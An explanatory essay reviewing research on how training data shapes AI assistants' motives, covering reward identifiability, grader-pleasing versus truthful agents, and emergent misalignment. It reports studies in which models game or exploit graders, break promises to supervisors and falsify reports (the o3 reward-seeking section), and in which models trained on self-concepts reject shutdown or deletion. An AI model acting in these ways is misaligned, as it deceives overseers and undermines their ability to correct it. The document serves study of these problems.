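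An error about patience can do more damage. Suppose the tests are slow, so the accurate report comes after six steps, and the demonstrator instead admits to not having run them. The demonstrator values the report at 10 points but discounts the future by 20% per step, so the report is initially worth 10 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.6 points, less than the 3 points for the admission. A learner that assumes a 10% discount infers that the report can't be worth more than 3/0.9⁶, or about 5.6 points. It treats impatience as a weaker commitment to accurate reporting, so it will undervalue accurate reports even when they take no time.

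A learner can also be wrong about which options people had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. For example, if an engineer wrote demonstrations without a search tool, a learner that assumes the engineer had one could conclude that the engineer dislikes citing sources. A note with each demonstration describing what the writer could see and do would prevent this mistake and take little effort to add.

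How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants the assistant to copy good conduct can accept a mistaken account of motives if the assistant copies the conduct well. But the account has to be right if someone will use it to predict conduct in a situation that nobody demonstrated.

### What other environments add

According to Skalse and colleagues, Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) found that combining behavior from several tasks or environments reduces the ambiguity about the motive. Cao and colleagues considered rewards that depend on the current state and the action, but not on what the action leads to.

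The coding example shows why this works. Suppose reward function C gives 4.5 points for running the tests, whether or not they produce results, and otherwise matches B. As long as the tests always work, an assistant with function C behaves exactly like one with function A or B. Suppose all three assistants then move to a machine where the tests always crash and end the task. A and B give no points for a crashed run, so those two assistants admit that they haven't run the tests and earn 3 points. C gives 4.5 points for a crashed run, so the third assistant runs the tests anyway. More demonstrations on the working machine could never have shown this difference.

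A and B still behave alike on the new machine, because potential shaping never changes which behavior is best. This is reassuring, since differences that no change of environment can reveal don't affect what a perfectly rational assistant does. The developer therefore needs environments that break the usual links between acts and results, such as ones in which a source is offline or the user knows more than the reviewer.

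### The truthful agent and the checker-pleasing agent

The same framework explains why, if a checker is always right, more data can't separate an agent that reports the truth from one that reports whatever the checker will mark as true. Their reward functions differ only on events that never happen, such as the checker marking a true report false. Skalse and colleagues point out that the rewards for impossible events can be changed arbitrarily without affecting an agent's behavior.

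Suppose the checker is wrong in 1% of situations, and an expert has labeled those situations correctly. The chance that n random examples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^n, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. If the checker were wrong in only 1 situation in 10,000, reaching 95% would take about 30,000 examples.

The calculation assumes the labels are correct. If the developer uses the checker's own marks as labels, the checker-pleasing agent fits all the data and the truthful agent appears wrong in 1% of cases.

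One example may also not be enough when labels are noisy. If 1 label in 100 is wrong, an example on which the agents disagree favours truthfulness by 99 to 1. If a learner starts out favouring checker-pleasing by 1,000 to 1, one such example reduces those odds to about 10 to 1, and a second reverses them. It takes 473 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least two on which the agents disagree.

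The agents must also be able to predict the checker's errors. Suppose the checker gives the wrong mark at random 1% of the time. Telling the truth then has a 99% chance of approval and lying has a 1% chance, so the checker-pleasing agent always tells the truth, and the errors don't separate the agents. An error that depends on the content of the reply is far more useful, because an agent that knows about it can exploit it. The preference model that favoured a fluent answer with the wrong number of presidential electors made this kind of error.

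A developer who knows of such weaknesses can write ten examples about them instead of waiting for one to appear among 299 random examples. Comparisons can even cover events that never occur in training. For example, raters could choose between an honest report that the usual checker would reject and a false report that it would accept.

Even these examples rule out only agents that aim to please *this* checker. The expert who wrote the correct labels is also a checker, and an agent that reports whatever the expert will accept fits all the new data. If the expert is rarely wrong, this agent will behave well as long as it thinks the expert will see its work. The developer would need another source of evidence to find out what the agent does when it thinks the expert won't.

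### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A developer may not know of any situation in which the grader is wrong. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changed. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

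*Reward-seeking* is trying to score well with whatever person or system is grading, as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any model that bases its behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They include models that seek approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining, because both kinds of model act alike while a grader is present.

The researchers could have read the model's written reasoning instead, and some of it was very direct. When a user asked for an odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, a late version of o3 returned 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning may not match its actions.

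Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team therefore fine-tuned copies of the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that presented a claim about the grader as fact. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse.

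The opposition between the two authorities is important. If a model had learned only that the grader likes list comprehensions, it might write more of them because it assumed that users like them too, or just because it had read so much about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, defines the *grader gap* as

rate(grader prefers f, other authority opposes f) − rate(grader opposes f, other authority prefers f)

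where each rate is how often that copy's output shows the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other authority. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model could be ignoring both or giving them equal weight.

The team measured gaps for three features of coding style on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little, so the training had not simply made o3 more responsive to authority in general.

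The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the work without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 trials.

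| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is perhaps the most worrying figure. That copy usually kept its promise, although it had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who tested only this copy would probably call it honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

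The gap between the rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The team suspects that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who was supposed to want honesty.

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy's gap favoured the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, which fits Redwood's judgement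 that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader will reward. They don't show how the released o3 behaves, since the tested versions had no safety training. The results also come mostly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues regard reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

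Other models may not show the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports failing to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 may be less capable than o3 or have had less reinforcement learning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

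### Variety as a remedy and a risk

The crashing tests and the fallible checker both suggest that a developer should vary the training situations. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, data from an additional environment can split a group of reward functions that a learner couldn't tell apart, but it never merges two groups. So with correct labels and unlimited data, more variety can help a learner tell motives apart and never makes it harder. Researchers at Anthropic have also measured a benefit from varied training environments.

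Reinforcement learning complicates this, because a grader scores every attempt, however much the tasks vary. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that seeks reward and correctly predicts each grader will score well everywhere, so training cannot penalise its motive. When a grader catches it misbehaving, the model may learn only that this kind of grader penalises this kind of conduct.

A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. The model treats each attempt at a task as either involving reasoning about the reward or not. If p is the probability that it does, the expected score is

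p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the average score of attempts that involve such reasoning, and b is the average score of those that don't. Suppose p starts at 1%, a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. Training raises p, because reward-seeking attempts score higher. It also raises b, as the model gets better at the task itself. If b catches up with a while p is still small, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears.

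In a varied set of tasks, specialised skills may not catch up with reward-seeking in time. Learning to lay out a tax form doesn't help much with debugging a website, but a habit of working out what the grader wants could help with both. With 1,000 such tasks, each specialised skill is practised on only one, while all 1,000 reinforce reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* reports a scaling law for this effect. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. A model that rarely reasons about graders is therefore safer, but enough variety could still turn it into a reward-seeker.

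The result depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking must score better on average at the start and carry over to new tasks at least as well as the specialised skills do, and the model must be able to work out what the graders reward. The post also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. It proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity, which would give much better evidence than the toy model.

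Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, makes a more general version of the argument. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

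The same argument can also favour honesty. The toy model's formula isn't specific to reward-seeking, so variety would favour any strategy that earns reward in every environment. Honesty is such a strategy if the graders reliably reward honest work, and the model then gains nothing by thinking about the grader. But if a confident false report can fool every grader, reward-seeking has an advantage in every environment.

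Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally strongly, and stresses that none of them is certain to arise. One reason is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the grader. A model that exploits the grader is then following instructions, so good motives can score nearly as well as reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because a model trained this way can still behave badly in other situations.

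The result therefore depends largely on the new tasks' graders. If a developer adds 1,000 tasks and scores them all with the same flawed program, a model that has learned the program's flaws can exploit them 1,000 more times. Auditing the program and correcting its scores would remove some of that advantage. Using several graders with different weaknesses may also help, because the model would have to work out which grader it faces before exploiting it, while an honest report would pass them all. The developer could then measure the grader gap before and after the extra training to see which way the model had moved.

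## Using what the model learned before character training

If an honest assistant and one that only satisfies its grader would write the same replies, the training data can't determine which of them a model becomes. What the model learned earlier can make one more likely. Earlier learning can also greatly reduce the data needed because, by the Occam bound, a disposition with a high prior probability needs few examples. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly used a few hundred or a few thousand examples, often all about one subject, to change how language models behave on many subjects.

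### Personas learned from human writing

The most developed explanation starts with pretraining. To predict how a story or a forum argument continues, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. A plausible next sentence depends on David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. By the end of pretraining, a model can write as many different personas. Fine-tuning then mostly selects one and refines it into the character that users talk to, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

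They suggest predicting what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other conversations too, so training on advice about brakes can affect how the model talks about money.

A simplified calculation shows how few examples this could take. Suppose the Assistant could be either an honest persona, which gives harmful advice in 1 reply in 1,000, or a malicious one, which gives it in half of its replies. Each harmful reply multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 500. Even if the honest persona were initially a million times more probable, three harmful replies would make the malicious one 125 times more probable. Good advice is much weaker evidence, because the malicious persona also gives it half the time. Each good reply only about doubles the odds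 of the honest persona, so it takes nine to cancel one harmful reply.

Several experiments fit this account. In one, described by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although no training example had shown it doing so.

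Other evidence comes from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Researchers find a *persona vector*, a direction in these activations, by averaging them over replies that show a trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't. Adding the vector while the model writes, called *steering*, strengthens the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable vectors in Olmo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. The vector for "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour had barely emerged when pretraining ended. If fine-tuning depends on such directions, some traits should need more examples than others.

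Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. For example, training an assistant to keep users engaged could produce a mechanism that switches to whichever persona holds a user's attention, even if no single persona aims to keep users engaged. They also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as literally updating probabilities, as the calculation above does.

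### One thousand examples

An early argument that little data is enough came from Meta. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from a collection of language tasks. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers tended to prefer this model's answers to those of a version trained on 52,000 examples. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

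The researchers' *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style or format to use with users. In their smaller experiments, more varied prompts improved results, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a toxic or malicious request, but the model answered safely on 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. That is impressive for 13 examples, though the other 987 may have helped by showing a level-headed author. The model was also far from reliable, answering safely on only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent and failing more often when the user only implied that intent.

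Later work found that teaching a model a style takes less data than teaching it a skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". It tested three model families and found that performance kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. In mathematics, a handful of examples changed how the answers looked, but reaching the highest accuracy took many more.

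*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to undefined terms. It proposes measuring how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. By this measure, further training after pretraining has a substantial effect, because far shorter programs can then reach the same strong performance.

Honesty is partly a matter of style and partly a skill. A thousand examples might teach an assistant to admit uncertainty gracefully, but recognising when it is likely to be wrong is a skill more like mathematics, and may take more examples to teach.

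### How bad conduct spreads from narrow data

In the best-measured case of a trait spreading from narrow data, the trait was unwanted. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers were about harming or ruling over people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

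Two controls help explain this effect. Training on secure code doesn't cause it, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough by itself. Training on insecure code that the user openly requested, for instance for teaching, doesn't cause it either. The replies in that control are much the same as in the original experiment, but they no longer suggest that their writer is malicious.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained models on these answers, then tested them with 44 prompts designed to draw out misaligned behaviour. Wrong advice on any subject produced broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about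 cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written reply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

Researchers examined 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's activations and found one that they named the "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues note that, in pretraining text, this feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is some of the strongest evidence for the persona account, because the researchers changed the feature directly and observed the effect on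 behaviour.

The damage was also easy to reverse in this case, since training the insecure-code model on 200 benign examples fully suppressed its misalignment. That doesn't fit the simple calculation about personas, in which 200 good replies could never outweigh 6,000 bad ones. Evidently, recent examples in fine-tuning can override a much larger number of earlier ones.

Narrow training can also reduce honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%.

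### Why the general lesson wins

A model trained on bad medical advice learns something much broader than giving bad advice about medicine, which experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict. To investigate why this happens, Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, forced a model to learn only the narrow behavior by adding a penalty whenever its predictions on other subjects departed from the original model's. They then compared the narrow solution with the general one.

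The researchers measured a solution's *efficiency* by how well it fits the training data for a given amount of change to the model's internal numbers, and its *stability* by how slowly that fit worsens when they add random noise to the change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. When the researchers removed the penalty, the narrow model drifted back to the general solution.

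One possible reason a general rule could fit narrow data better than a narrow rule is that the narrow rule requires the model to judge whether each question falls under it. Suppose a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions assigns a 95% probability to a question about sleeping badly before an exam being medical. If it then gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95, its log loss is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. A model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to classify the question, so it can bring this loss close to zero.

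The result also seems to contradict the size principle, by which even a few narrow examples make a narrow rule much more probable. But ordinary fine-tuning scores only how well the model predicts the reply to a given question, not how well it predicts which questions appear. A narrow rule and a general one can predict the same replies to medical questions, so the absence of other questions from the training data doesn't favour the narrow rule. The outcome then depends on which rule the model learns more easily. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

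Developers who want a broad trait may be able to teach it with examples about one subject, if the broad trait is easier to learn than one limited to that subject.

The exact rates are less reliable than the general effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers. It also says the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested.

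Small details of the data can also mislead researchers about how many examples a model needs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to repair it with about 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared. So the 200 examples that repaired GPT-4o shouldn't be treated as a standard amount for other models and data.

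### Why the number of examples can mislead

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured how much individual training examples matter. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They then gave each example an *influence score*, which measures how closely the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights lines up with the change that would make its test answers more harmful.

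To check the scores, the researchers retrained the model on different selections, with 12 runs for each. One selected 5% of the harmful data, about 295 examples, led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another 5% led to only 20%. A random 5% did at least as much damage as the full set.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| A random 20% removed | about 45% |
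| The most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Only a highly influential 5% | up to 60% |
| Only a weakly influential 5% | about 20% |

Removing data could therefore make the problem worse, because the least influential examples partly diluted the rest.

A single pass through 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect, but at 16 examples per update it gave the model only about four updates. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the number of updates in full training, the most influential 1% produced most of the original misalignment and the least influential 1% produced hardly any. Saying that a trait took 59 or 295 examples to learn therefore means little without saying how many times the model saw them.

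People can't easily find the most influential examples by looking for the worst advice. A separate model that rates harmfulness identified some of them, but removing the examples it rated most harmful barely changed the result. The most influential examples also differed between models, so it is best to compute influence scores with the model that will be trained. Part of the effect comes from how well each selection teaches the narrow task of giving bad career advice. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

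Developers can check a data set with less compute before any training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes feeding 20 sets of false statements through a base model and measuring its activations along persona vectors, including one for dishonesty. The sets covered four subjects at five levels of wrongness. Within each subject, the dishonesty reading rose with the level of wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But across all 20 sets, the reading barely correlated with how misaligned the trained models became (0.05), because the subjects started from different baselines. A developer could therefore use this check to compare two drafts of a medical data set, but not to compare a medical data set with one about sport.

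What an example shows about its writer seems to matter more than whether it contains a mistake. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated evil-character answers to user questions from Wang and colleagues' data. Training models on these answers produced far more misalignment than training them on incorrect advice, and left their general knowledge nearly intact.

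The size of this difference is uncertain. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment from the incorrect advice, while Paulo and colleagues found a lot using data from the same source and models from the same families. The two teams used different judges and definitions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Training a persona on purpose

Maiya and colleagues used the same flexibility to train personas deliberately. For each persona, they started with about ten written statements, used them to make comparisons, and then generated 12,000 transcripts. For the comparisons, they wrote several prompts to bring out each statement, had a language model write more, and added the prompts from LIMA. Most of the transcripts were the partly trained model's answers to ten prompts about itself, repeated 1,000 times each. One of these prompts was a request for a long Wikipedia-style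 biography. In the remaining transcripts, the model talked to itself for ten turns. The team trained 11 personas this way, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

To see how far the change went, the researchers repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge inferred the choice from the reply. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models also moved away from opposing traits such as arrogance, even though the ten statements described only what the persona should be like, as one would expect if training selected a whole character.

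The trained personas were also harder to remove than ones created by prompting or steering. The researchers gave the models eight instructions to drop any role-play, then used a classifier to identify the persona from the replies. Models with prompted personas often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering worked well in two of the models but poorly in the third, and it sometimes produced exaggerated or incoherent text. A judge rated the trained models' replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. It rated them more coherent than prompted replies in 89% and 93% of comparisons for two models, but only 57% for the third.

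Training on the transcripts as well as the comparisons made the model better at returning to its persona in its next reply when the untrained model had written the first reply in a conversation. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 after training on comparisons alone.

These results mostly concern manner, and training a model to sound caring doesn't necessarily make it caring. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, each in its own voice. The "flourishing" persona was meant to tell hard truths, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after training on that persona. TruthfulQA doesn't separate honesty from accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the model became less honest, but it isn't evidence of improvement either.

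### Changing what a model says it is

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how much a model would infer from a plain description of itself. They wrote five descriptions of what "I" refers to: the model's weights (its trained internal numbers), the process now running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. For each description, they trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues. They excluded any example that stated or implied a preference, intention or action, and had another language model check the rest.

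They then told each model that a maintainer planned to end one of these five things, with no loss of performance, and asked whether it approved. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal.

Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the plan would end something a model did *not* identify with, so the models had not become more protective in general. Models that identified with their weights approved of being shut down 74% of the time when an identical copy would remain, compared with 47% for the original models.

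The training data specified when these models would end but didn't describe ending as bad. The models must have picked up that idea elsewhere, most likely from human writing, in which characters usually want to go on existing. A developer can therefore train a preference into a model without writing it down, and may do so by accident. The tests used written scenarios, so they don't show what such a model would do if it controlled its own servers.

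### Adding good examples to pretraining

A developer can also change the available personas before character training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. About 1% of one model's data was added synthetic documents about AIs that choose well in high-stakes situations, and another model got a similar amount about AIs that choose badly.

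The researchers tested the models on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding the good documents reduced this to 9%, while adding the bad ones raised it only to 51%. On questions the researchers had written no documents for, the good documents still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, and the bad ones made no difference. Removing most text about AI from the ordinary data helped less than adding good documents, lowering the rate on the main questions to 31%.

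Much of the benefit survived later training. Both models went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The one per cent came to about 5.5 billion tokens, some 1,800 times the 3 million tokens of advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used. Much less may be enough if it is added late. Adding 500 million tokens of good documents at the end of pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after later training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

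The good documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written actions, which is much easier than a long task with real opportunities to deceive.

### Does good conduct spread as easily as bad?

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a few hundred bad examples can make a model broadly bad, so a few hundred good ones might make it broadly good. Some direct tests support a version of this idea.

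In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 good replies to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model improved significantly on a broad safety test, including on kinds of request they had filtered out of the training data.

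A general habit of refusing could explain that improvement, but not why the models also picked up the outlook behind their training replies. The researchers based those replies on four constitutions, three of them drawn from ethical theories. The model trained on narrow consequentialist replies, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules regardless of the outcome.

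Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training data with conversations about health, which a grader scored for traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. The table shows four of these evaluations, and higher scores are better on all of them.

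| Evaluation | Ordinary training | With health conversations | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% | 72% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | 23% |
| Deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% | 17% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | 31% |

The largest gain in points came where the model started lowest. The 3.7-point gain on general misalignment could easily be due to chance. A model that already behaves well has less room to improve, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean the training taught it little.

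Small gains are also hard to detect. If bad training raises an assistant's rate of dishonest answers from 1% to 20%, about 40 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. If good training halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the same chance of detection requires about 4,700 answers from each. Some of the apparent difference between the effects of good and bad data may come from tests too small to show an improvement.

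Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that bad conduct isn't inherently easier to teach. Their ordinary model had about as much room to get worse as to get better, and the good documents had six times the effect of the bad ones. Ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AIs, so the model may have learned little from more of them. For an assistant that has already had safety training, bad examples are the more surprising ones.

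The number of examples that can corrupt a model, such as 295 pieces of bad career advice, is therefore a poor guide to how many honest replies would bring an assistant from 99% honesty to 99.9%. A dishonest assistant would also give most honest replies, such as a correct explanation of how to sort a list. Examples in which the assistant has something to lose by being honest are more useful. Suppose an assistant has deleted a user's files by mistake, and an honest persona would admit it 99 times in 100 but a dishonest one only once. In the simple calculation, a single admission favours the honest persona by 99 to 1, about as much as six or seven ordinary good replies combined.

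## Choosing whether examples teach rules, cases or reasons

A developer writing a training example in which an assistant admits to deleting a user's files by mistake can have the assistant explain its admission in several ways. It might cite a rule that it must report every deletion. It might point to a similar case, such as an overwritten spreadsheet that its owner could restore because someone spoke up in time. Or it might give a reason, such as that the user may be relying on those files and the backup expires tonight. The assistant admits the mistake in each version, so a developer who only counted examples would treat them as equal. Developers disagree about which kind to rely on, and in some experiments the choice mattered far more than the number of examples.

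### Why Anthropic prefers judgement

Askell and colleagues grant in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules have advantages. People can predict what a rule-following model will do and easily see when it breaks a rule. Rules also don't require the model to have good sense, and they make it harder for users to manipulate it into behaving badly. But rules often don't cover every situation, and a model that applies a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose.

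They give two reasons for preferring judgement. First, they think Claude is capable enough to use it, much as an experienced professional works without a checklist. Second, they think narrow training could affect Claude's behaviour more broadly. If Claude is trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That lesson could spread to conversations on any topic.

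The experiments on narrow data make this worry plausible, since training GPT-4o on bad car advice was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank. But an unnecessary referral is much weaker evidence of bad character than dangerous advice, so an overcautious rule probably does less damage.

Askell and colleagues still keep a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. For example, Claude must never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons, however good the argument for it seems. They think firm rules make most sense when a mistake would be very costly, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would reward people for manipulating it. They also try to explain their rules, because they want Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out the rules itself.

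### Why OpenAI writes its rules down

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company's models should behave. It contains a small set of rules that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for putting so much in writing. Users can tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended, and can object if it is intended. Staff in research, policy and law can discuss the same text. An assistant usually knows little about a user's situation, and specific policies make its behaviour more predictable than judging each case afresh would. Testers can also check a model's behaviour against the written policies.

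OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective. But intelligence doesn't tell even a very capable model which trade-off to make when people disagree about values. If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, the model would set the limits itself, and people would have no written version to debate.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was writing personally, adds the political argument in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) that people can debate a rule, settle on it, and then all follow it, even those who disagreed. He also thinks character matters in situations nobody foresaw, but he wants a model to use its moral sense there as a judge does, to interpret the rules rather than make up its own.

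Most of these arguments are about how people govern a model, not how a model learns. Publishing a rule lets people debate it, even if explaining the reasons is the best way to train the behaviour. The companies may differ less in practice than their documents suggest. When Barak tried prompts on ChatGPT and Claude, the two models' responses were more similar than different. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions such as communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

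Written rules are also less definite than they look. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 user queries that put principles in model specs into conflict. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities, where the text alone doesn't determine what the model should do.

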